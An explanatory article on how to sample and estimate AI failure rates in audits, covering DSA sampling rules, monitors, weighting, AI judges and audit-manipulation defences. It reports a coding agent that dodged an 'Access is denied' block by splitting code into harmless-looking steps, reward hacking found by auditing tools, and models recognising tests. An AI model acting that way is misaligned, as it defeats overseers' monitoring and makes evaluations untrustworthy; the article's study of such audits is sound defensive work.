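The last problem is stopping when the result looks good. Suppose the true prevalence is 1 in 1,000. An auditor reads 3,000 conversations, finds a failure, dismisses the batch as bad luck and draws another 3,000. Each batch has a 5% chance of containing no failures, so an auditor who keeps drawing has a 40% chance of getting a clean batch within ten tries. If the auditor reports only that batch, readers will wrongly conclude that prevalence is below 0.1%. An auditor who checks the running total every evening and stops when it looks good makes a milder version of the same mistake. The remedy is to fix the sample size, or an exact rule for extending it, before reading anything, and to report every case drawn.

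### The EU's sampling rule for platform audits

EU law sets some of these conditions, but only for large online platforms and search engines. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, requires the largest of them to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) governs how the auditors work. Its Article 12 covers sampling and is unrelated to Article 12 of the AI Act, which covers logs.

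The regulation covers services that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It mentions chat functions built on language models, but only as features of such services. A chatbot outside these services is not covered unless the Commission designates it.

Under Article 12, the auditor must choose the sample size and method so as to minimise "detection risk", the risk of missing a relevant error or omission in what the company has told the auditor. The company may not interfere in the choice. The sample must be representative, and the article lists what the auditor should consider where appropriate:

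- the whole period under audit
- changes to the service, or to the context in which people use it, during that period
- features of the algorithms, such as personalisation
- other relevant divisions in the data
- concerns about particular groups, such as children and minorities

The audit report must justify both the size of the sample and the method.

Under these requirements, an auditor who took every case from one convenient day would struggle to defend the sample as representative of a year. The European Commission also suggests in its introductory text that auditors sample from each group of users that personalisation creates, or state a margin of error and explain why it is acceptable.

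Article 12 sets no minimum sample size or confidence level. Auditors must reach "reasonable" assurance, which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. One auditor could read 25 cases and another 30,000, and both could comply if they justified their sample sizes.

### Sampling by type of risk

Sekwenz and colleagues argue that no single sample can serve a whole platform audit, because the law covers very different risks. An auditor looking for election disinformation needs posts from the weeks before the vote, in the languages of the countries voting. An auditor checking how a platform treats repeat offenders needs to sample accounts rather than posts. Some posts also make sense only with the discussion around them. For example, a reply that agrees with an antisemitic remark may look harmless on its own.

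They would therefore draw a separate sample for each risk. Two reviewers would judge every item against written criteria for that risk, and a team of experts would settle disagreements. The article proposes this method but does not test it, though the arithmetic supports its main point. Suppose 2% of the assistant's conversations are about medicine and all 1,000 failures are among them. One in 200 medical conversations would then be a failure, so a random sample of about 600 of them would give the auditor the same 95% chance as 30,000 from the whole log.

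The saving depends on first finding the medical conversations. A search for medical terms may miss a parent who asks how much of the pink syrup to give a four-year-old. Sekwenz and colleagues see the same difficulty with keywords and hashtags, which vary with language and context. A sample of medical conversations also provides no evidence about failures in other conversations.

Drawing separate samples also requires many cases. The Digital Services Act names four broad categories of risk, and the EU has 24 official languages, which makes 96 combinations. Showing that prevalence is below 1% in each would take 300 clean cases per combination, or 28,800 in all.

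### What published audits reveal about their samples

Some published platform audits state their sample sizes, but many do not. Sekwenz and colleagues compared the first round of reports, from 2024, and found that practice depended largely on the accounting firm. EY explained its rule for choosing sample sizes in a separate section. KPMG drew random samples and took more cases where it saw more risk, but gave less detail. Deloitte said it used mathematical models to set some sample sizes, but did not name the models or explain when it relied on its own judgement instead. Its audit of the online shop Zalando does give one sample size, for a test of whether 16 notices were answered within a 30-day deadline. If Deloitte had drawn the 16 at random and found every reply on time, up to 17% of all replies could still have been late.

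In its audit of Google Play, which Google (2025) published, EY usually sampled 10% of the cases, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 25, when it also had evidence from other controls or tests. When it had only one control to test, or relied on direct tests alone, it either enlarged the sample, for instance to 60, or did further work, which could include obtaining statements from Google's management. It treated an error rate above 5% as material.

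Sixty clean cases almost exactly meet that threshold, with an upper bound of 4.9%. Twenty-five clean cases put the bound at 11%, so they aren't enough to show that errors are below 5%. If EY found one error among 25 cases and judged it random, it tested at least 15 more. It treated a systematic error as a breach straight away. One error in 40 gives roughly the same bound as none in 25, so the extension is reasonable if EY was right that the error was random.

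Other tests appear to have been even smaller. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, quotes a test from EY's audit of Facebook in which the firm inspected "a submission" and confirmed that the sender had received an automatic receipt. He concludes that the first-round auditors apparently did no broad empirical testing. Statistically, one clean case rules out only failure rates above 95%. It may still be fair evidence about a receipt that simple software sends the same way every time, but it is much weaker evidence about a language model, whose answers to the same question can vary.

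Auditors reached favourable conclusions even when figures were missing. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the public versions of four first-round reports. EY reached a positive conclusion after writing that it had validated how YouTube tells children from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but it gave no accuracy figure and no method. KPMG reached a negative conclusion after admitting that it could not establish whether TikTok's recommendation settings had worked throughout the period. Four reports from two firms are too few to establish a pattern, but Solarova and colleagues are right to worry about a system in which the auditor that is more open about gaps in its evidence gives the worse verdict.

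In the second round, X (2025) published an audit by the accounting firm BDO with an appendix called "Test Procedures and Sampling Methodology". The appendix describes inquiry, observation and inspection, but gives no sample size or method of drawing a sample. The public version also blanks out much of what BDO inspected in individual tests, so some figures may be hidden. KPMG (2026) could find no audit report from the shopping platform Temu or the pornography site XNXX as of December 2025.

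## Directing review towards likely failures

A random sample of 30,000 of the assistant's conversations would contain only about three failures. Auditors need more examples than that to understand how wrong doses happen, so they also read conversations that an automated monitor, a user report or a rule has flagged as possible failures. Reviewers then triage the flagged cases, sorting them by urgency and reading the most serious first.

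Flags make failures easier to find but harder to count, so an auditor who wants both examples and a count has to review randomly selected cases as well as flagged ones.

### Where auditors look for failures

Automated monitors cover the most cases. The simplest search for particular words or error messages, and the most elaborate are AI models that read a whole conversation and judge it against written definitions. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds to measure how often AI agents refused to do cybersecurity exercises. Searching the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because the agents refused in many different words. An AI model given definitions of four kinds of behaviour did much better, choosing the right category in 99.0% of cases in a check on 400 transcripts.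 Monitors may do worse on behaviour that is harder to recognise than a refusal, such as dangerous medical advice.

User complaints and incident reports can reveal problems that nobody designed a monitor to find, but they miss many failures. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found that confirmed user reports on the image-sharing site Pinterest tracked the prevalence of rule-breaking content only weakly. One reason they give is that some users don't report harmful content they were looking for.

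Professional users can also under-report failures. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested software they had built to remove signs of race from police reports before California prosecutors decide whether to charge someone. Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete removal in 0.698% of cases, but the developers' own test found it in 3.3%. The two figures come from different documents, so under-reporting may explain only part of the gap.

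Unusual length and technical errors are easy to check for because both are already in the log. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading agent runs that ended in a tool error or nearly reached their length limit, as well as successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, in case the agent found an unintended shortcut. These signals can miss a wrong dose if the answer is of ordinary length and causes no technical error.

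Auditors can also use software to group similar conversations and then read a few from each group. This helps because failures tend to cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that language models fail in systematic patterns, and describes a method that learns which kinds of input cause failures and samples more of them. If three of the first ten conversations about children's medicines contain a wrong dose, the auditor can read more from that group. The auditor will probably still miss an isolated failure in a large group of harmless conversations.

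After an incident, an auditor can search old records for the same mistake. Suppose a parent complains that an assistant gave the wrong dose for a child. A search for the exact wording of the answer would find near-copies, while a search for any question about a child's dose would find related mistakes but leave the auditor much more to read. Dubois and colleagues also suggest asking an AI model what changed across the whole database after a certain date, which might show that the wrong doses began with an update. These searches can go back only as far as the operator's logs.

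### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports the company's figures for the system's first five months. The monitor is a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reads each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of its end. It gives suspicious sessions a category and a severity level and passes them to people.

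The monitor checked tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, and in many of those OpenAI's staff were provoking bad behaviour as a test. No real conversation triggered the highest-level alert, which covers rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent works towards a hidden goal.

These figures show that a monitor can reduce a log too long for people to read to about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate each one. The alerts also led to fixes. In one case, an agent met an "Access is denied" error, tried several ways round it, and split a suspicious piece of code into harmless-looking steps before working within the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became rarer but did not stop.

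However, OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how many incidents the monitor misses in real use, so the absence of top-level alerts is hard to interpret. If misses are independent, a monitor that catches half of the events that warrant a top-level alert would have a 6% chance of missing all of them if four occurred. A monitor that catches one in ten would have a 5% chance of missing all of them if 28 occurred.

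OpenAI has some evidence that the monitor is sensitive. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, although Tarre does not say how many there were. If there were 20, the monitor could miss up to 14% of the incidents that employees notice, and the comparison does not cover incidents they overlook. The latest monitor also performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI notes that this test is easier than real use in several respects.

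Less than 0.1% of traffic goes unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups. If there were 20 million runs in total, that could be almost 20,000 unmonitored runs, many more than the 1,000 that triggered alerts.

### What the flagged cases leave unknown

To learn about missed failures, an auditor has to read cases that the monitor passed. Dubois and colleagues recommend this for any monitor that records only what it flags. For the assistant, suppose a monitor has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. It would sort the month's 10 million conversations like this:

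| | Failures | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |
| Unflagged | 100 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,101 |

The auditor can see only the totals. About 8% of the flagged conversations are failures, so a random sample of 500 will contain about 41. From that sample, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that between about 6% and 11% of flagged conversations are failures, or roughly 650 to 1,200 in all. This estimate is useful and takes about 17 hours of reading.

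The unflagged conversations are much harder to assess. If the auditor reads 5,000 of them at random, there is a 95% chance that none will be a failure. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 5,000 conversations is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.06%, or about 6,000 missed failures among 10 million conversations. The monitor's true sensitivity is 90%, but on this evidence it could be as low as 13%. Finding no failures in 30,000 unflagged conversations would still be consistent with about 1,000 missed failures.

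The auditor can find missed failures more easily if the monitor gives each conversation a score rather than a yes or no. Suppose 90 of the 100 missed failures are among the 100,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold for a flag. A random sample of 5,000 from that group would contain four or five failures on average, though the ten failures outside it would remain almost impossible to find.

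### Stratified sampling and weights

Sampling the flagged and unflagged conversations separately is a simple form of stratified sampling. The auditor divides the log into groups called strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each result by the size of its stratum. Write N for the number of conversations in the log, N_h for the number in stratum h, and n_h for the number reviewed in that stratum:

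```
estimated prevalence = sum over h of (N_h / N) × (failures found in h / n_h)
```

If the auditor finds 41 failures among 500 flagged conversations and none among 5,000 unflagged ones, the estimated failure rate is 0.0089%, or about 894 failures. Dividing the 41 failures by all 5,500 conversations reviewed would give 0.75%, or almost 75,000 failures.

Another way to get the same estimate is to weight each failure by the inverse of its selection probability. Write π for the chance that the auditor would select a particular conversation:

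```
estimated failures = sum of 1/π over the failures found
```

Each flagged conversation had a 500 in 10,899 chance of being selected, so each failure found among them counts as about 22 failures. Each unflagged conversation had a chance of about 1 in 2,000, so a failure found among those would count as about 2,000. If the auditor reads every complaint, complaints form a separate stratum in which π is 1, and each failure counts once. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) traces this method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

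The auditor also has to decide how many conversations to read in each stratum. Proportional allocation follows the sizes of the strata. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, also takes account of how much the verdicts vary within each stratum. For n reviews in total:

```
proportional:  n_h = n × N_h / N
Neyman:        n_h = n × (N_h × S_h) / (sum over j of N_j × S_j)
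```

S_h is the standard deviation of the verdicts in stratum h. If a share p_h of its cases are failures, S_h is the square root of p_h(1 − p_h). It is largest when half the cases are failures and zero when every case gets the same verdict. If some strata cost more to review than others, *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) also divides N_h × S_h by the square root of the cost per case.

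For the assistant, N_h × S_h is about 3,000 for the flagged conversations and 31,600 for the unflagged ones. Neyman allocation therefore gives almost 9% of the reviews to the flagged conversations, though they make up only 0.1% of the log. The table compares three ways of dividing 5,500 reviews when the true number of failures is 1,000.

| Allocation | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error, in failures |
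|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6 | 5,494 | about 1,300 |
| Equal | 2,750 | 2,750 | about 605 |
| Neyman | 477 | 5,023 | about 467 |

The 500 and 5,000 in the example are therefore close to the best possible division, but the error is still almost half of the true total. In 95% of samples, the auditor finds no unflagged failures and estimates a total of about 900. In most of the other samples, the auditor finds one, which counts as 2,000 failures, and estimates about 2,900.

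*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in other weighted estimates of rare failures. When the sample missed most of the forms a failure could take, the estimates were usually far too low. They were far too high when one rare failure happened to appear and accounted for most of the estimate.

### Choosing the allocation in practice

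Neyman allocation requires S_h, which the auditor doesn't know before the audit. Auditors often estimate it from a pilot, a small first sample from each stratum. Morikawa and colleagues warn that rules that take pilot results at face value can increase the error more than tenfold when the pilot is small. For example, a pilot of ten unflagged conversations would almost certainly contain no failures. The auditor would then estimate S_h as zero and stop reading unflagged conversations, even though most of the uncertainty comes from them.

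*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) avoids an estimate of zero by adding half a case to the count of failures and one case to the size of the pilot. After ten clean conversations, the estimated failure rate is 0.5/11, or 4.5%. That is thousands of times too high for the assistant's unflagged conversations, and using it would send nearly all the remaining reviews to them. When failures are this rare, the auditor would probably do better to rely on earlier audits or a reasoned guess.

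An automatic score can also guide how human reviews are allocated. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that this helps when the score is most uncertain in the groups where human verdicts vary most. Otherwise, it can increase the error.

Choi and colleagues tested allocation on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. They grouped answers from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, by stated confidence and simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. When they drew the same number of answers from every group, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points. Proportional allocation reduced it to 2.46 points. Neyman allocation with the true values of S_h, which a real auditor would not have, reduced it only slightly more, to 2.41 points.

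Models in the study often misjudged their own accuracy, but this did not bias the estimates because the simulated audits used stated confidence only to group answers. Much of the improvement came from comparing against equal allocation, a weak baseline that spent many reviews on groups with few answers. A simple random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points. GPT-5.5 also got about one question in five wrong, but when failures are as rare as the assistant's, proportional allocation is much worse than Neyman allocation.

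### Giving every case a chance of selection

Weights can correct for uneven selection only if every case had some chance of being selected. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, study services in which an AI model scores every case and people check some of them. They prove that an unweighted average of the checked cases can remain wrong no matter how many cases people check.

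In one of their examples, the AI's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are exactly right, so the true average quality is 0.5. People check every case that scores above 0.5 and very few of the others, so the average quality of the checked cases is close to 0.75.

Ao and colleagues advise managers to give every eligible case a positive chance of review, record that chance, and use it in the estimate. An auditor who read only the assistant's flagged conversations would never find the 100 unflagged failures. Because thresholds and monitors change, auditors need the record to work out the right weights later.

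A minimum rate of 1 in 2,000 for every segment of the assistant's log would require about 5,000 reviews a month. This would cover every segment, but with too few reviews to assess the small ones. A language with 20,000 conversations would get about ten reviews, and even if none found a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend extra reviews for rare but critical categories, such as conversations with people in a mental health crisis. The weights keep these extra reviews from distorting the overall estimate.

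Pinterest has used a design of this kind every day for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views that go to content that breaks a rule, and make each post's chance of selection proportional to:

```
number of views × (risk score + small constant)
```

The constant gives even posts with very low risk scores a chance of selection, and new posts without a score can receive the day's median score. Each selected post's contribution to the estimate is divided by that post's chance of selection, so poor risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

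An auditor can safely skip a group of cases only if checking them could not change the audit's conclusion. Ao and colleagues compared four combinations of AI model and instructions that sorted 385 banking queries by topic. All four gave the same answer for 338 queries, so checking those could not show which combination was best. Checking only the other 47 reduced the average number of human labels needed from 222 to 28. To find out how accurate the best combination was, an auditor would still have to sample from the 338.

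### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculations so far treat the reviewer's verdict as correct, but reviewers make mistakes and disagree. One doctor might fail an answer because it omits a warning about liver damage, while another passes it because the dose is right. For subjective standards, Dubois and colleagues recommend having several reviewers judge each case without knowing the monitor's decision. The auditor can then combine their verdicts by majority vote or with a statistical model of how the reviewers differ.

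If the auditor knows the reviewers' sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening, can recover the true prevalence p from the observed rate q:

```
q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)
p = (q − (1 − Sp)) / (Se − (1 − Sp))
```

Correcting the measured rate for reviewer error works well for common failures. If reviewers with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity mark 9.25% of the assistant's answers as rude, the corrected rate is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5%.

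When failures are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the monitor's specificity. The assistant's monitor flags 0.109% of conversations. If its specificity is exactly 99.9%, an auditor who uses that value in the formula gets the correct count of 1,000 failures. An auditor who uses 99.91% instead gets about 2,100, and one who uses 99.89% gets a negative number. Measuring specificity that precisely would take almost 400,000 conversations that the auditor already knew to be acceptable.

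Reviewers' mistakes distort the estimate most among unflagged conversations, where each failure found counts for about 2,000. A reviewer who wrongly fails 1% of good conversations would fail about 50 of the 5,000 sampled, which would inflate the estimate by 100,000. A second reviewer should therefore check every failure found in this group. When its estimate jumps, Pinterest similarly has experts check the posts that contributed most before it accepts the change as real.

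All these corrections need some trusted verdicts. Choi and colleagues point out that if nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are, one verdict per case generally can't establish the true rate. Repeated reviews or a panel of experts can help, although reviewers with the same training may make the same mistakes.

### What AI judges can add

An AI judge is a language model that reads a case and gives a verdict. Pinterest found that AI judges made labelling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review, with decisions of comparable quality. However, Dubois and colleagues warn that some AI judges give higher ratings to longer answers, and sometimes to their own outputs or those of similar models. AI judges also sometimes report content that is not in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues suggest requiring judges to cite the relevant lines. They also suggest that researchers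 retest a judge whenever its underlying model changes.

A judge can be right most of the time and still be of little use for estimating a failure rate. If 80% of answers are correct, a judge that passes every answer is right 80% of the time but detects no failures. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers. They asked whether measuring a judge's error rates would take fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly, assuming the judge was free to run.

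On MMLU-Pro, using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as direct checking. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that includes images, no judge reduced the number of labels needed. GPT-5.5 passed 84% of the correct answers, but also 40% of the wrong ones. These results apply to multiple-choice questions, and a judge with lower error rates would save labels more often.

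People can also correct a judge case by case, without a separate estimate of its sensitivity and specificity. Count a verdict of failure as 1 and a pass as 0:

```
estimated failures = cases the judge fails
                     + sum over reviewed cases of (human verdict − judge's verdict) / π
```

If the assistant's monitor serves as the judge, the auditor starts with the 10,899 conversations it flagged. People review 500 of these and overturn 459 of the flags. Each reviewed conversation represents about 22 flagged conversations, so the auditor subtracts about 10,005. The result is 894, the same as the stratified estimate, with just as much uncertainty about the unflagged conversations.

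Walia and colleagues used a related method to test their redaction software. They corrected an AI judge's verdicts with a small stratified random sample of human labels, because the judge and the software might miss the same things. The judge also tended to be too strict, and sometimes failed a document for mentioning someone's height or the name of a county, details the software was not meant to remove.

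Human review is most valuable where the LLM judge is weakest. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found that varying the rate of human review between strata saves the most when the judge predicts human verdicts well in some strata and poorly in others. An auditor of the assistant might have the judge review most complaints about politeness and send most dosage questions to a pharmacist.

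Some AI auditors create the cases they examine, and small changes in setup can then produce very different results. In the auditing tool Petri, one model invents a scenario, a second (the target) responds to it, and a third scores the response from 1 to 10. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) changed only the background material that the auditing model received. The study tested four pairs of auditing and target models, usually with 20 runs for each setup, and had three AI judges score the results.

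The largest effects were on reward hacking, in which a model uses an unintended workaround to complete a task. When the auditor could read transcripts of the target model's earlier attempts at a similar test, the average score rose in all four pairs, from 1.7 to 6.1 in one of them. Giving the auditor only a summary of the test produced most of the same increase. In another pair, giving the auditor a real codebase lowered the average from 4.8 to 1.3. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on the two other behaviours they tested, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions.

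The three judges agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These results may not fully apply to an AI judge that reads old logs, because it cannot change what the system did. Its verdicts can still depend on its instructions and background material, so auditors should settle both before the review begins and use the same setup when they compare the judge with people.

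## Keeping the choice of cases from the developer

An auditor can draw a large random sample and still get a misleading result if the developer knows in advance which cases the sample will come from. For example, if the assistant's developer learns that the auditor will read only conversations from the first week of each month, it could have pharmacists check medical answers in those weeks. The auditor would then learn little about the rest of the month.

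A developer can skew an audit without intending to deceive anyone. A safety team that hears the auditor is interested in children's painkillers will probably correct those answers first and leave equally dangerous answers about asthma inhalers for later. EU law forbids large platforms from interfering in their auditors' choice of sample, but a company that can predict the sample can improve its results without interfering.

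The auditor can sample logged conversations by drawing record numbers at random after the operator has handed over the log's Merkle root, when the operator can no longer alter the records unnoticed. New questions are harder to protect because the developer's system receives each one before answering it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that a company can make its system look better in an announced audit than it is for ordinary users.

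### The Meta Ad Library

Reuters described a real case in December 2025, based on internal Meta documents (article republished by Carrier Management, 2025). In 2024, Japanese regulators were upset about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, some with fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

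The regulators judged Meta's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its services. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam ads. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". In the last four days of the effort, the staff found no such ads. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not require verification. Meta later compiled lists of likely search terms for other countries.

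Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading. He said the company had removed the ads from its services as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform. Deleting the ads did protect some users, but the search results no longer reliably indicated how many scam ads remained. Suppose there are 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' searches find 500. If the company deletes only those 500, the same searches find none, although 95% of the scam ads are still running.

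Stone also cited a 50% fall in user reports of scams over the past year. That is better evidence than the searches, though Pinterest found that user reports only weakly tracked how prevalent harmful content was. The dispute over Meta's scam ads continues. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), the EU's top regulator warned the company on 3 December 2026 that it could face a large fine.

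### Asking as an ordinary user

One defence is to ask questions through ordinary accounts, so that the developer cannot easily tell the auditor from a customer. The questions then usually arrive one at a time. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that this makes manipulation harder than when the developer sees the whole list before answering. Asking one question at a time also lets the auditor choose each question based on earlier answers.

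A personalised service may answer a new account differently from a long-standing one because the new account has no history. The auditor must also behave like a customer, since an account that asks 300 questions about doses in one afternoon looks like a test.

Official access is not always a good substitute. The European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had breached their duty to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

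An auditor with official access can check that access by asking the same questions through ordinary accounts and comparing the answers. If a loan-scoring program always gives the same output for the same input, even one mismatch needs an explanation, though it may be an innocent one, such as an update between the two requests.

A chatbot's answers to the same question vary, so the auditor has to compare failure rates. Suppose a wrong dose appears in 20 of 200 answers to ordinary accounts but only 4 of 200 answers through the official channel. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about 1 in 1,000 audits. Samples of this size would be too small for failures as rare as 1 in 10,000.

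### Private knowledge of the right answers

Sometimes the auditor cannot pose as a customer, for instance when a bank scores only real applicants. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor who instead holds a private set of cases with known correct answers. The auditor sends the cases to the company and checks whether its decisions are fair between groups and about as accurate as a good system's. A company that changes many answers to look fair will usually make more mistakes, which the accuracy check may reveal.

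The auditor has to keep this knowledge private, so a public benchmark is a poor choice. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows exactly what the auditor considers plausible can always find answers that pass both checks, if such answers exist.

Companies can hide unfairness even when the set is private. In simulations, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used US census records to predict whether people had jobs, and photographs of celebrities to predict features such as smiling. They measured fairness by demographic parity, which compares how often two groups receive the favourable decision. If a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points. The simulated companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points.

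The simulations then increased the number of audited cases from 100 to 5,000. The gap that a company could hide shrank towards zero in only one of four set-ups, the one about smiling. Good systems make few mistakes on that task because it is easy, so a few extra mistakes stand out. In the other three set-ups, a company could still hide some unfairness from an auditor with 5,000 cases.

### The chance of catching a changed answer

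Godinot and colleagues add check questions to the audit. These are questions whose ordinary answers the auditor already knows, either from people paid to judge the cases or from the company's public service. The auditor detects manipulation if the company has changed the answer to at least one of them:

```
chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k
```

- n is the number of cases in the audit.
- m is the number of cases whose answers the company has changed.
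- k is the number of check questions.
- q is the chance that the company cannot tell a check question from the others.

Each check question has a q × m/n chance of exposing a change, so the formula has the same form as the one for finding at least one failure in a random sample.

Suppose an audit covers 400 loan applications, including 20 check questions that the company cannot recognise, so q is 1. If the company changes 2 answers, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. If it changes 40, the chance is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If the company could recognise half of the check questions, q would be 0.5 and the chance of detecting 40 changed answers would fall from 88% to 64%.

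If half of the 400 applicants are men and half are women, each changed decision moves the gap between them by half a percentage point. A company with a gap of 6 points could therefore meet a limit of 5 points by changing two decisions. Even with 100 check questions, the auditor would have only a 39% chance of detecting this.

### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

The protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose keeps the developer from knowing which answers matter:

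1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large candidate set, for example 2,000 loan applications. Either side can propose cases, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
2. The developer runs its model on all 2,000 applications and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the table, so that the auditor can detect any later change.
3. The auditor secretly chooses 400 applications. It picks most of them at random and includes a few as check questions.
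4. The auditor fetches those 400 answers by private information retrieval, which hides from the developer which ones it fetched.
5. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups and compares the answers to the check questions with the ones it already knew.

Private information retrieval lets someone fetch a record from a database without revealing to its owner which record it was. Suppose the developer's table holds four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the second. The auditor writes the selection as 0, 1, 0, 0 and encrypts each number, so the developer can't tell the 1 from the zeros.

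The developer multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the results. The encryption allows this arithmetic without the numbers being decrypted. Multiplying by zero removes every answer except the second, so the total is the second answer in encrypted form, which only the auditor can read. Practical versions arrange the answers in a grid to save time.

Hiding the choice takes little time. Fetching one answer took about a thousandth of a second from a 128-kilobyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte table. The developer also has to prepare the table and run its model on applications that the auditor never looks at, but it doesn't have to modify the model or reveal how the model works.

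### How much hiding the choice helps

Godinot and colleagues tested the protocol on records of credit card defaults, the COMPAS data on reoffending, and Twitter posts labelled for hate speech. They trained a classifier on each dataset and measured its gap between groups. They calculated how many answers a dishonest company would change to hide half of that gap, and how likely the auditor would be to notice. The auditor read half of the candidate set. The table shows five of the seven results, all with 50 check questions.

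| Dataset and groups compared | Answers changed, known audit set | Answers changed, hidden audit set | Chance of detection, known | Chance of detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

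Hiding the audit set roughly doubled the chance of detection where that chance was low. The company had to change about four times as many answers, but the candidate set was twice as large as the audit set, so the share of changed answers only doubled. A company that knows the audit set can stop changing answers once the gap is within the limit, but one that doesn't know it has to allow for an unlucky draw, and in these calculations it removed the whole gap.

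The hate speech result remained poor because the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases and the original gap was less than one percentage point, so a few changes were enough to hide half of the gap.

These percentages come from the detection formula, not from attempts to catch a real company. A company willing to run a higher risk of failing the audit could change fewer answers and would be harder to detect.

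Godinot and colleagues tested the protocol only on binary classifiers, which give one of two answers, and only for demographic parity. They extend the proof to equal opportunity, which compares how often people who merit the favourable decision receive it in each group. They expect the protocol to work for other measures if an auditor can calculate how much changing one answer affects the measure. To use it on a chatbot's medical advice, an auditor would first need a reliable way to turn each answer into a verdict.

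The developer also knows the whole candidate set, so it could improve its answers to all 2,000 applications without changing its real service. The check questions give the auditor some chance of noticing this, especially if their known answers come from ordinary accounts.

### When the model itself recognises a test

Even if nobody at the company knows about an audit, the model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the runs in each group of artificial tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. When they cut real conversations off after a user's message and had the model write a new answer, it classified 5.12% of the resulting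 conversations as tests. The model seemed to rely mainly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions.

Without being asked about tests, GPT-5.2 also mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning, in 26.8% of runs designed to detect scheming and 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI says that many of its traditional tests already use prompts from real traffic, so this comparison does not describe all of its testing.

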